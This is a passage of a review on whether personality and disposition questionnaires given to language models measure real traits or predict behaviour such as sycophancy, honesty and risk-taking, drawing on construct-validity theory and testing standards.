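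When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation was +0.40 for the three tasks other than implicit bias, close to the human figure. Across all four tasks, correlations for individual models ranged from +0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best Big Five correlations on the same three tasks were +0.06 to +0.07. Of the 88 Big Five correlations for single models, three were significant, about as many as chance would produce. Two of those three were in the wrong direction.

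This comparison favours the specific items. Only these items mentioned a policy, so the researchers built a strong contrast into half of each model's observations. For honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias, the data form two clusters, one for each policy, with no gradual trend. The 54 observations therefore contain much less information than 54 independent observations would. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge the asymmetry and defend it by saying that they wanted to test specificity.

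The Big Five scores also varied mostly by chance, which cannot predict behaviour. Without a persona, a model's openness score under one combination of settings was unrelated to its score under the same combination in another conversation (r = 0.01).

A second version of the experiment, with 30 personas, is better evidence against the Big Five. In this version, the scales were about as internally consistent as in human data, with average alphas of 0.79 to 0.86. Openness scores correlated at 0.61 across conversations, but the scales' scores still did not predict what the models did.

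Both versions correlate observations within a single model, so neither settles whether the Big Five can distinguish one model from another. The researchers also compared the models' averages. Models with higher neuroticism took fewer risks, as expected from human studies, but models with higher openness showed more implicit bias, the opposite of what was expected. With 11 models and eight such comparisons, neither result is secure.

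### Moving the task to a separate conversation

People rarely give a model a questionnaire before using it, so Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, under the same settings. The table gives the average correlations for the specific items.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 |
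| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 (+0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (+0.66), kept a clearly positive overall correlation. Qwen3 235B's correlation fell from +0.72 to −0.14. The honesty result also depends on a few models. Three had correlations between 0.86 and 0.97 in separate conversations, while seven had correlations of 0.15 or lower.

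Personas made the models' answers more stable across conversations, but no model that had lost its positive correlation between test scores and behavior regained it. The average correlation rose only to +0.09 for sycophancy and fell to +0.38 for honesty. A persona can therefore give a model a distinctive and repeatable self-description without a matching change in what it does.

### How a questionnaire changes the next answer

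The sycophancy result could mean that the models described themselves differently in the two set-ups, or that they behaved differently. A difference in behaviour is more likely, because the models' questionnaire answers correlated at 0.59 across set-ups, but their behaviour at only −0.02.

The likely cause is priming. A questionnaire about a policy stays in the conversation and can act as a weak instruction to follow that policy. The models gave way to the conflicting opinion in 0% of cases on average after questions about independent judgement, in 43% after questions about deferring when uncertain, and in about 55% without any questionnaire.

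These averages show how priming can create a correlation. Suppose a model rates independent judgement at 6 out of 7 and deferring at 4. In a shared conversation, it follows the independence policy in every case after being asked about independence, and the deference policy in 43% of cases after being asked about deference. It follows the higher-rated policy more closely, so the correlation is positive. In a fresh conversation, it defers in 55% of cases and judges independently in 45%, whichever policy the earlier questionnaire described. It now follows the higher-rated policy less closely, so the correlation is negative even though the ratings have not changed.

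Even a questionnaire that mentions no policy can change a model's later behavior. After the Big Five items, the models gave way in 17% of cases instead of 55%, and they turned over 13.2 cards in the risk game instead of 8.9. A safety test that puts questions about a model's character before the sycophancy check could therefore seriously underestimate how sycophantic the model is in ordinary use.

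The questionnaire barely changed implicit bias, and its negative correlation persisted in separate conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people whose effort to suppress a bias makes it stronger. A simpler explanation is that the models endorsed unbiased sorting and then sorted by stereotype in every condition. Their behaviour would then always fit the policy they rated lower, without any effort to suppress the bias. The researchers' check on the raw bias scores supports this explanation, since the difference in a model's endorsement of the two policies correlated only weakly with the difference in its bias after the two questionnaires (r = 0.16).

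Yang and colleagues deliberately used the conversation's influence. Before each decision, they prompted the model to state its personality traits, identify which ones mattered in the situation, and plan how to act consistently with them. This narrowed the gap between self-description and decision in 12 of 13 models. The method could help a developer keep a chatbot in character, but it does not make a questionnaire score a better predictor of what the model does without that instruction.

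### Designing a fair test of prediction

A study that claims to predict behaviour in ordinary use should give the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. Adding a shared-conversation condition is still worthwhile, because the difference between the two conditions shows how much the agreement between questionnaire scores and task behaviour depends on the questionnaire being visible. The study should also run the task without any questionnaire as a baseline. In the sycophancy experiment, this baseline showed how far the questions had shifted the models' behaviour.

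The items should match the behaviour in the claim. Items about agreeableness are too broad to test whether a model will change a correct answer under pressure, and a single sycophancy task is too narrow to test a claim about agreeableness in general. Matching is not enough, since the specific sycophancy items failed to predict behaviour in separate conversations, and self-report and behaviour also differ when the items are written for models. The score also needs adequate reliability.

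A claim must also be about the kind of respondents the study compared. Jung and colleagues compared models with one another, which is the right comparison for choosing the least biased model. Most of the correlations in the later study describe how a single model's answers and behaviour vary together across prompts, so they cannot support a ranking of models.

Another drawback of specific items is that researchers must know the behaviour in advance to write them, and they can then often test the behaviour itself. Running a card game or a set of dilemmas on a chatbot takes little effort compared with observing people over months. Questionnaires would save the most effort where behaviour is rare, dangerous or expensive to stage, such as misconduct during a long autonomous task. The four tasks in this experiment were all short exchanges, and Kocielnik and colleagues caution against extending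 their results to longer tasks in which a model acts on its own or uses tools.

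## A questionnaire written for models instead of humans

Most of the questionnaires that failed to predict models' behaviour, including the one in *The Personality Illusion*, were about human attitudes or personality. They may have failed because human concepts fit models badly, or because models' descriptions of themselves are a poor guide to their behaviour whatever the concept. Google Research's *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs* warns of the second possibility, that the dispositions a model claims in a questionnaire may not carry over to realistic, open-ended use.

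In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Juan Manuel Contreras tried to separate the two explanations by using items about things models do. The scores were very consistent but nearly unrelated to people's ratings of the same models' behaviour.

### Finding scales in the models' own answers

Contreras began with 12 kinds of behaviour, including refusing requests, hedging, apologising and elaborating. Each had 20 statements and five scenarios, for 300 items in total. The models rated statements such as "I would rather over-refuse than under-refuse" and "I tend to end responses with a caveat or disclaimer" from 1 to 5. For each scenario, they chose which of four responses they would be most likely to give.

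In March 2026, 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. They included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The models also answered the 44-item BFI for comparison.

An exploratory factor analysis of the first 15 runs then grouped the statements, treating each model's 15 runs as one respondent. A statement stayed in the questionnaire if it loaded at least 0.40 on one factor and below 0.30 on the others. One hundred of the 240 statements qualified and formed five scales.

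| Scale | Content | Items | Alpha | Split-half congruence | Cross-run stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapting to the user, enthusiasm, rapport | 29 | 0.972 | 0.976 | 0.991 |
| Deference | Treating instructions as fixed, withholding judgement | 26 | 0.974 | 0.973 | 0.965 |
| Guardedness | Caution with ambiguous requests, over-refusal | 16 | 0.936 | 0.968 | 0.975 |
| Boldness | Unusual phrasing and examples, expressing taste | 10 | 0.930 | 0.957 | 0.992 |
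| Verbosity | Unrequested background, disclaimers and offers | 19 | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.994 |

Cross-run stability is the correlation between the models' scores in runs 1 to 15 and in runs 16 to 30. It shows that chance hardly affects a score averaged over so many answers. But every run used the same prompts, so it doesn't show how the models would score on reworded items.

Split-half congruence compares the loadings from the two sets of runs. If a and b are an item's loadings in the two halves, Tucker's congruence coefficient is

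φ = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

and it equals 1 when the two patterns are proportional. Values of 0.95 or more usually count as the same factor. Both halves came from the same 25 models, however, so the coefficient cannot show that a different set of models would produce the same factors. Contreras therefore repeated the analysis 17 times, leaving out one developer each time. In 13 of the 17 analyses, every factor kept a congruence of at least 0.90 with the original. Without OpenAI's four models, the figure for Verbosity fell to 0.61.

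The five-factor model fitted poorly in the confirmatory analysis. When each item could load on only one factor, CFI was 0.53, but the preregistered plan (published before data collection) required more than 0.90. RMSEA just met its limit of 0.08. When items could load on several factors, CFI rose only to 0.65. CFI tends to fall as the number of items per factor grows, and it reached 0.81 in a 30-item version. With so many items and so few language models, a low CFI is weak evidence that the factors are wrong. It does mean that five factors leave much of the pattern in the answers unexplained. The unexplained part can recur in both halves without lowering the congruence.

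The number of factors is also partly a matter of choice. The main rule in the preregistered plan was parallel analysis, which keeps only factors stronger than those found in random data. It suggested 19 factors, but Contreras chose five because the larger solutions were harder to interpret and replicated less well.

### Scales whose items all point the same way

The original statements were about half forward-keyed and half reverse-keyed, a balance that separates a trait from a tendency to agree. The selected scales lost that balance. In the published scoring list, agreeing with any of the 29 Responsiveness items or 26 Deference items lowers the score on that scale, while agreeing with any item on the other three scales raises the score.

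Some of these items contradict each other. Two of the Responsiveness items are "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification" and "I follow a user's instructions exactly as stated". A model that agrees with one should tend to disagree with the other. But their loadings, once converted to raw answers, are −0.80 and −0.49. If other factors are ignored, these imply a correlation of about 0.39, meaning that models that agreed more with the first statement also tended to agree more with the second.

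Response bias would produce this result, and it also inflates alpha on one-sided scales, as in Meyer and colleagues' data. Similarly, in Contreras's own BFI data, extraversion had an alpha of 0.93 on its forward-keyed items alone and 0.17 on the full scale.

The three strongest correlations between the new scales also have the signs that a shared tendency to agree would produce. Responsiveness correlates at −0.63 with Boldness and +0.43 with Deference, and Deference correlates at −0.64 with Guardedness. The other correlations are weak (at most 0.28 in absolute value), so one general bias cannot explain all five scales. Verbosity is easier to defend than Responsiveness because most of its statements describe compatible habits. Still, the high alphas do not show that the scales measure the dispositions they are named after.

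### Comparing self-descriptions with behaviour

For the behavioural check, Contreras wrote 20 casual requests, four for each scale. One asked for the beginning of a fairy tale about a princess and a dragon, and another asked how many litter boxes two cats need. Each model answered each request five times, which produced 2,500 responses.

A panel of 151 people gave 906 ratings across 300 of these responses. They rated each response on five statements, one per scale, such as "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked" for Guardedness. Raters saw a reversed version of a statement half the time on average, which limits the raters' own response bias. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) also rated the 2,500 responses on the same statements, but none rated responses from its own developer's models.

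Averaged over the five scales, self-report correlated with human ratings at only 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18), while human and judge ratings correlated at 0.51. The models therefore differed in ways that independent observers could recognise, but the questionnaire mostly did not measure those differences.

Noisy human ratings could have hidden a real link between those ratings and the self-report scores. To measure the noise, Contreras repeatedly split each model's human ratings into two random halves and correlated the halves across models, adjusting for each half being shorter than the full set. The observed correlation can then be divided by the highest value the two reliabilities allow. For Guardedness, that maximum is √(0.62 × 0.975), or 0.78, where 0.62 is the reliability of the human ratings and 0.975 is the stability of the self-report score.

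| Scale | Reliability of human ratings | Self-report and humans | Same, corrected | Humans and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Deference | 0.31 | −0.10 | −0.18 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | 0.62 | about −0.14 | −0.18 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

Four of the five correlations stay small after the correction. The result for Guardedness is the most informative of these, because people's ratings of it were the most reliable and agreed best with the judges' ratings.

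Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 with human ratings is 71% of the maximum of 0.56. When Contreras analysed each request separately, the correlation was positive for 13 of the 20, with an average of 0.22. But self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12), although human ratings of verbosity did follow word count (0.44). It was somewhat better at predicting how often a model offered further help (0.35). The correlation with human ratings may also depend on a few models, since leaving out one developer's models could lower it to 0.20. GPT-5.4 Nano's self-reported verbosity was 3.7 standard deviations below the average, and a single score that extreme can strongly affect a correlation across 25 models.

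Other text measures supported self-report no better. If anything, models with higher Responsiveness scores used fewer exclamation marks. Guardedness scores correlated at 0.39 with a count of refusal phrases, but that count was a poor measure, because people rated models that used more of these phrases as less guarded. The phrases were apparently polite redirections more than signs of real reluctance.

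These results make it hard to attribute the gap to human concepts alone. But self-report doesn't always fail. Kocielnik and colleagues found that answers to questions about one specific behaviour could predict it when the questions stayed in the conversation. Some scales also didn't closely match what the raters judged. The Guardedness scale, for example, includes being more concerned with accuracy than with agreeableness, which has little to do with holding back from a request. Verbosity may have done best partly because it had one of the closest matches, since the raters judged whether the response contained more information than the user had asked for.

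### Why model judges can flatter a questionnaire

Many researchers use models as judges because they are cheaper than people. Doing so here would have changed the conclusion about Responsiveness, since self-report correlated at 0.53 with the models' ratings and at 0.18 with human ratings.

A judge and the model it rates may have learned similar ideas of how a helpful assistant sounds. If the model's self-description and the judge's ratings both follow that standard, they will agree even where people would rate the responses differently. Excluding judges from the same developer does not prevent this, because different developers train their models in similar ways.

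Judges can also use a different standard from people, even for length. Their verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, about twice the correlation for human ratings. But length does not explain the Responsiveness result. After Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, the correlation between self-reports and the judges' ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.67.

The finding is suggestive at best. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 has a p-value of 0.042, which would not be significant after correcting for testing five scales. Contreras also tested whether a single trait could underlie all three measures. If it did, self-report and human ratings should correlate at least as strongly as the product of the other two correlations, 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The observed correlation of 0.18 is lower, but the estimates are too uncertain for Contreras to reject a single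 trait.

Noise could also explain part of the difference. The judges rated about 100 responses per model, while people rated only 7 to 19. Correcting for noise in the human ratings raises their correlation with self-report from 0.18 to 0.26, which closes some of the gap. A study that relies on judges should therefore have people rate enough of the same responses to check whether the conclusion holds.

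### Rating statements and choosing actions

The scenario items provide another check on self-report without needing observers. If a model's claim that it hedges reflects a real self-image, the model should also choose the hedged response in a scenario. Across matched kinds of behaviour, scores from the statements and the scenarios had an average correlation of −0.067, so knowing which models scored highest on one format did not help predict which would score highest on the other.

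Five scenarios make a short test, so random error could have weakened the correlation. But if both formats measured the same dispositions, error alone should still leave the average correlation positive. Contreras concludes that scenarios involve a different response process from statements. Both formats are self-reports, so they disagree even before either is compared with behaviour.

The correction for noise treats self-report as almost perfectly reliable because the scores barely changed between identical runs. But if the scenarios count as a parallel form, the reliability is close to zero, and no correction could recover a meaningful link with behaviour.

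Changing only the wording can be much less disruptive. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) also built their scales from the structure of models' answers. One scale covers claims that training tends to suppress, such as distress and loss of control, and the other covers claims that it encourages, such as warmth and absorption. They gave 41 models three versions of the scales with no item text in common. Scores on the same scale correlated at 0.84 across versions, compared with 0.27 for scores on different scales. Over eight months, the scores correlated at 0.93.

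Only four of the 24 items on each scale were reverse-keyed, so a tendency to agree may have contributed to the 0.84. But that tendency would also have raised the correlation between the two scales, which was low, and this suggests that it was not the main cause. Self-descriptions can therefore stay consistent under rewording when the topic and the task stay the same. Plisiecki and colleagues also asked the models to answer about their own functional equivalent of each human state, and this changed the ranking considerably. Scores under the two instructions correlated at 0.60 on the first scale and 0.43 on the second.

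### How much 25 models can settle

With 25 models, the confidence interval for a single scale extends roughly 0.35 to 0.45 on either side of the estimate. The Responsiveness result of 0.18 is therefore compatible with either no link or a fairly strong one, and correcting for noise widens the range further. The average over the five scales is more precise, and the upper end of its interval, 0.18, is only about 0.28 after a rough correction. A strong link across all five is therefore unlikely for these models and requests.

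That interval does not include the uncertainty from the choice of requests. Four requests per scale cover very little of what people ask chatbots. When Contreras used only the four requests written for each scale, the correlation with human ratings became 0.35 for Guardedness and −0.42 for Responsiveness. Neither correlation was significant after correction for multiple tests. The human ratings for the four Responsiveness requests had a reliability of about zero, and one model had no ratings on them.

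A single author also wrote the items, chose the number of factors and named them, and no independent team has yet repeated the study on new models. An earlier version of the paper had a scoring error: some items were not reversed before averaging, so the affected scores mixed items that pointed in opposite directions. In the corrected version of October 2026, the average correlation with human ratings moved from −0.01 to 0.09. A positive correlation for Guardedness disappeared, and the evidence that judges and self-report share a bias became weaker. The average stayed near zero, but the single-scale results changed enough that they need replication before anyone relies on them.

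## Whether models have a trait for human tests to measure

Contreras's items described things that models do, but the scores did not match the models' behaviour. Perhaps models have no trait of the kind such questionnaires try to measure. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues come close to this view in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2026, first released in July 2025). They ask researchers to stop reading scores on human tests as measurements of human traits in AI systems, and to develop tests for AI systems instead.

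### The argument against human tests

Sühr and colleagues compare a personality test for a language model to a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot was dead.

The argument starts from how psychologists build a test. Developers choose an area of human behaviour, propose traits that organise it and write items for each trait. They then give the items to a sample from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and use factor analysis to estimate how strongly each item reflects each trait. They revise the items until the results fit the theory, and a score gets its meaning from this whole process.

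The factor loadings were estimated from a human sample and may not apply to a language model, which is not part of that population. Sühr and colleagues call this population mismatch. They add that the traits themselves may not transfer, because these traits organise the behaviour of people, who have bodies and social lives (construct mismatch). They conclude that treating a model's score as a measurement of the human trait is an "ontological error" unless the test has been validated again for models.

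These premises support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title. The loadings may or may not differ, so a validation study is needed before anyone interprets the scores. The term "ontological error" is also too strong, because it means a mistake about what exists, and the fault described is a missing justification. It would be a mistake about what exists only if models lacked the trait, and Sühr and colleagues concede that "we cannot prove that LLMs lack personality". The robot comparison is persuasive because everyone already knows that robot arms have no pulse.

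Their criticism of studies that find human-like averages is stronger. In one human sample, average trait scores on the BFI-2 ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. A model that gives the same answer to every item scores 3 on a balanced scale, so it can look human without responding to the content. If the averages differ, a researcher can say that the model has a different personality. Comparing averages is therefore a weak test of whether the model has the trait.

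### One item in people and in GPT-4

Sühr and colleagues give the example of the BFI-2 item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Its loading on open-mindedness, the questionnaire's name for openness, was 0.60 among 470 people and 0.25 across 100 runs of the June 2023 version of GPT-4. These loadings are standardised, so their squares give the share of the variance in the answers that the trait explains, which is 36% for people and about 6% for GPT-4.

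Sühr and colleagues offer two explanations. The item may measure open-mindedness less well in GPT-4 than in humans, or GPT-4's answers may not reflect the same traits as human answers. They conclude that in either case the item cannot measure GPT-4's personality.

But the item could also work equally well in both groups. A standardised loading depends on how much the respondents differ in the trait:

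standardised loading = λ × standard deviation of the trait / standard deviation of the answers

Suppose that λ is 0.8 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.64 in both groups. If people's trait levels have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standardised loading is 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.60. If the trait levels in GPT-4's runs have a standard deviation of only 0.2, the standardised loading is 0.16 / 0.66 = 0.24. Invariance concerns λ itself, which is the same in both groups.

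Runs of one model under one prompt should differ very little in any trait, and 18 of the 60 items had to be left out because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. The example is therefore weak evidence that the scores are not comparable. Better evidence comes from the persona experiments that Sühr and colleagues published in 2023, in which no model reproduced the five-factor pattern.

### What failed invariance leaves open

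A measurement invariance test compares the answers of people and models with the same trait level, so it assumes both groups have the trait. If models have no level of extraversion, they can't be matched with people on it.

When an invariance test fails, models may have the trait but respond to the items differently, they may have dispositions with a different structure, or they may have nothing that corresponds to the trait. Sühr and colleagues likewise write that without invariance, either the test is flawed or personality works differently in models, "if it exists at all".

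Scores can be meaningful without being comparable. Suppose one town records its temperatures in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit, and a researcher treats the readings as if they were on the same scale. If the true temperature is in degrees Celsius, the first town's thermometers have an intercept of 0 and a loading of 1, while the second town's have an intercept of 32 and a loading of 1.8, so invariance fails for both parameters. A reading of 50 means dangerous heat in the first town and a cool day in the second. But both towns have a temperature, and each town's readings still rank its own days correctly.

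The level at which invariance fails gives some evidence about whether models have the trait. If only the intercepts differ, the items still belong together in both groups, and both probably have the trait. If the models' answers do not even show the expected factors, as in the 2023 experiments, it looks more as if the models lack the trait. Even then, the result applies only to the respondents in the sample, who were mostly characters that a model played.

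Passing the test would not prove that a model has the trait either. In Wang's study, GPT-4o simulated 2,000 students whose answers reproduced the factor structure of a motivation questionnaire, but this does not show that GPT-4o itself is motivated to study.

*A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology* (2022) distinguishes construct validity, a feature of a measure, from construct legitimacy, a feature of the construct (the attribute the test is meant to measure). Agreeableness could be a legitimate construct for models even if the BFI-2 does not measure it in them.

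Other evidence suggests that models have dispositions of some kind. They differ reliably in how they rate particular words, and in Contreras's study human raters and model judges partly agreed on how the models' behaviour differed. Whether any of these dispositions should be called by the name of a human trait depends on what makes a construct legitimate, and the two best-known theories of construct validity differ on this.

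### Meaning from a network of relations

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* for cases in which no single outcome can define what a test measures. In their theory, a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a system of laws that connect it to other constructs and to observable things. A psychologist would explain what anxiety is by stating the laws in which it occurs.

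"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. Further studies find that it correlates at 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness, at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair thinking, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or career goals. Of the two, only anxiety explains the whole pattern, so a psychologist can be fairly confident that the test measures proneness to anxiety.

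To show that a model is agreeable, researchers would need a theory that predicts several different results. The theory might predict that a model with a high agreeableness score gives way more often in negotiations, seems warmer to human raters and scores no higher on unrelated traits. Some of these results must involve observable behaviour, so correlations between questionnaires are not enough.

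So far, such predictions have often failed. *The Personality Illusion* found that self-reported traits did not predict behaviour, and Lin describes networks that appear in one task and disappear in another. When models wrote stories in character, their questionnaire scores correlated somewhat with human ratings of the characters' personalities.

The results were less orderly in simulations of Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter tells the participant to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks. Models prompted to be highly agreeable disobeyed much earlier than models without a personality prompt. Many stopped before the learner showed any distress, when the least agreeable models were still obeying. Lin sees this as a reversal of the expected relation between agreeableness and obedience.

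According to Cronbach and Meehl, a failed prediction can mean that the test does not measure the construct, that the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or that the experiment tested the prediction poorly. In the Milgram simulation, the theory may be wrong, because agreeableness includes both going along with others and caring about them, and here the two require opposite actions. The prompt may have made the models care more about the learner.

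A researcher may revise the theory in this way, but Cronbach and Meehl require new data to check the revised version. They are stricter about using a test in practice. In that case, the burden of proof is on the test, and negative evidence is a reason to stop using it until someone resolves the conflict.

Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as an attribute "of people", but their theory can also apply to things other than people. They point out that physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a laboratory, although no one instrument measures both. The same laws connect both measurements to one quantity. Agreeableness could likewise be the same construct in people and in models even if no questionnaire item measured it in both, provided that it had the same relations to other traits and to behaviour in each.

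### Traits as causes of the scores

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They consider a network of correlations insufficient. By their definition, no pattern of correlations could make a test a valid measure of agreeableness in a model that had none.

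Establishing that an attribute exists can take decades. Sühr and colleagues give the example of working memory, which psychologists proposed in 1974 as something more than short-term memory. Many experiments over the following decades showed that the two are connected but distinct.

Causation should be easier to study in models than in people. Sühr and colleagues note that researchers can change a model's parameters, training data or context and check whether its scores change as the theory predicts. But a change in scores is not enough to show that the test measures a trait, because a persona prompt can change the scores without necessarily changing the model's own traits. A better experiment would train a model to concede more often in negotiations, without using personality words, and then check whether its answers to agreeableness items also change.

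Taken literally, Borsboom and colleagues' definition can also make a test valid for something other than the trait it is named after. If models differ in how readily they agree with statements, and this changes their scores, a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items is a valid measure of response bias. The definition also sets no minimum strength for the causal effect, so an agreeableness scale on which the trait caused 10% of the variance and response bias caused the other 90% would be valid for both. Cronbach and Meehl avoid this problem by asking how valid a test is for a construct, instead of whether it is valid.

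*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes the causal theory as hard to defend for language models. The paper is about tests of ability, but the same difficulty applies to tests of personality. Supporters of the causal theory might reply that interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of models, can identify the components that produce an ability.

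*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) provides some evidence of this kind for personality. It represents more than 380 traits as scales with two poles and uses models' internal activity to derive how the traits relate to one another. The resulting structure matches one derived from millions of human ratings of fictional characters.

This is good evidence that models have human-like concepts of traits. A model needs such concepts to portray a kind or a cruel character, but it can have a concept of kindness without being kind. To satisfy Borsboom and colleagues' definition, researchers would have to find something inside the models that differs between models and influences both their questionnaire answers and their behaviour.

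### Six characteristics of personality

In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn and colleagues reviewed the evidence on six characteristics that many psychological theories attribute to personality traits.

| Characteristic | Evidence or argument in favour | Evidence or argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Internal to the individual | Answers are often internally consistent | Scores change with the test format, and answers may only reproduce patterns in training text |
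| Stable over time | Some repeated tests gave similar scores | Retest coefficients are rare, and one study found limited stability |
| Consistent across situations | A fixed architecture could produce a stable core | Scores change with prompts, personas and conversation partners |
| Different between individuals | Some studies found different profiles | Most found the same socially desirable profile |
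| Relevant to behaviour | Personality prompts change posts, essays and risky choices | Self-reported traits often fail to predict honesty, sycophancy or social bias |
| Useful as a description | Trait words may help describe how models interact with users | Many items do not apply to models, and models often refuse to answer them |

Zierahn and colleagues find that models do not fully meet any of the six, and conclude that the tests do not measure anything equivalent to human personality. However, the evidence is uneven. They call the evidence on stability over time insufficient and inconclusive, so it does not show that models are unstable.

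Some of the evidence on consistency across situations comes from studies that told models to adopt a personality. An actor who fills in a questionnaire in character will also get a different score, but that doesn't show that the actor has no personality. Score changes caused by a new answer format are stronger evidence against a trait, because the prompt didn't ask for a different personality.

The finding that models share one desirable profile is evidence against differences between models, but a tendency that all models have can still be a disposition. If every chatbot gives way when a user objects, knowing this does not help people choose between chatbots, but it is important to anyone who relies on their answers.

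The first and last characteristics also reflect different ideas of what a trait is. Borsboom and colleagues take a trait to be an internal cause, so a trait claim in their sense needs evidence of something inside the model. A claim that uses the word only to summarise behaviour does not need that evidence.

Zierahn and colleagues leave open whether models have traits of their own. They suggest that a model may have stable characteristics that meet all six criteria without resembling human personality. Their candidates include how strictly a model follows instructions, its style and its ability to adapt.

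### Traits as summaries of behaviour

Many researchers who use trait words for models make no claim about inner states. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the Big Five traits people would attribute to a model's dialogue changed with its assigned role and style, even when the personality in the prompt stayed the same. The paper treats these traits as impressions the text creates and states that its findings do not imply that models have personality in the psychological sense.

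This descriptive reading avoids the question of internal causes but still involves predictions. Cronbach and Meehl allow constructs that are only "inductive summaries" of behaviour, but they point out that even a summary goes beyond the data, because it implies that unobserved behaviour will follow the same pattern. A researcher who calls a model agreeable on the basis of 50 conversations expects it to be agreeable in the 51st. A researcher who uses the word only to summarise the answers to one questionnaire makes no claim about conversations.

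Sühr and colleagues distinguish reflective measurement, in which the trait causes the answers, from formative measurement, in which the researcher defines the score as a weighted combination of the answers. A formative score therefore depends on which answers the researcher includes and how much weight each one gets.

Which of two models scores higher on a test can depend on how the test weights its subjects. MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Suppose one model answers 80% of the law questions and 60% of the chemistry questions correctly, and another answers 70% and 90%. If every question counts equally, the first model leads by 77% to 73%. If the two subjects count equally, the second leads by 80% to 70%. A summary of a model's agreeableness can likewise change when a researcher includes more negotiations and fewer requests for comfort, so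 the researcher needs to justify the mix of situations.

### New items and other structures

Adapting the items can partly fix the construct mismatch. If the adapted items apply to people as well as models, researchers can give them to both and test invariance properly. The adapted questionnaire would still need its own evidence of validity, as Contreras's did.

Researchers could stop giving models human questionnaires and still use the methods behind them. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (Zhuang et al., 2025) recommends using psychometric methods to estimate the latent traits behind models' test scores. Sühr and colleagues also want to use factor analysis and nomological networks, but they object to carrying over human traits and items without checking that they apply.

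Models may also have traits that work differently from human ones. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* describes a model's traits as volatile, distributed and generated anew in each context, and calls for a separate theory of personality for models. Such a theory could be correct, but if it predicts only that scores will vary, no result could count against it. To be testable, it would have to predict which situations change a model's behaviour and by how much.

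Cronbach and Meehl's theory allows traits of this kind, because a construct can imply a stated probability that its owner will act a certain way in a given situation. Suppose that a model gives in during 10% of disputes about facts and 60% of disputes about morality. Its overall rate would be 35% in a test with equal numbers of both and 20% in a test with four factual disputes for every moral one. The overall rate would look unstable, but if the two separate rates held up in new disputes, the model would have a stable disposition.

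## What a trait claim should report

Researchers will keep publishing trait claims whether or not models have traits in the human sense, so readers need to know what evidence to expect with these claims. Psychologists worked out most of the principles for human tests. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American associations for educational research (AERA), psychology (APA) and educational measurement (NCME), is the main statement of them. The 2014 edition doesn't mention language models, but later proposals adapt its principles to them.

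### From human tests to language models

Under the 2014 Standards, a researcher validating a score first states explicitly what it is supposed to mean and what it is for. The researcher then lists the propositions that must be true for the score to have that meaning and use, looks for evidence on each, and considers rival explanations. Suppose a company wants to use an agreeableness score to predict whether a chatbot will treat customers considerately. The items must cover considerate treatment, the score must not depend on the layout of the questionnaire, and chatbots with higher scores must treat customers more considerately. Strong evidence for one proposition does not make up for missing evidence on another.

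Evidence for an interpretation of a test score can come from five sources: the content of the items, the process by which respondents arrive at their answers, the internal structure of those answers, their relations to other variables, and the consequences of using the test. AERA, APA and NCME also require anyone who interprets a score in a way that nobody has validated to justify the new interpretation. A researcher who gives a human questionnaire to a chatbot therefore can't rely on the evidence that the questionnaire's developers collected from people.

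Löhn and colleagues (2024) set out requirements for using human psychological tests on language models. Citing them, Lin writes that studies of models often lack much of the evidence from the five sources, and that testing models raises problems with no direct parallel in human testing, such as dependence on the prompt, the settings and the earlier conversation.

Lin's dual-validity framework, first released in June 2025, adds rules for causal claims, in which a researcher changes something and reports that the trait changed. Li and Qi (2025), for example, studied cultural differences by prompting simulated Chinese people in Chinese and simulated Americans in English. Any difference could have come from the language instead of the culture, and separating the two would have required prompting both groups in both languages. The framework also requires reliability before strong claims about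 a trait, and construct validity before strong claims about causes.

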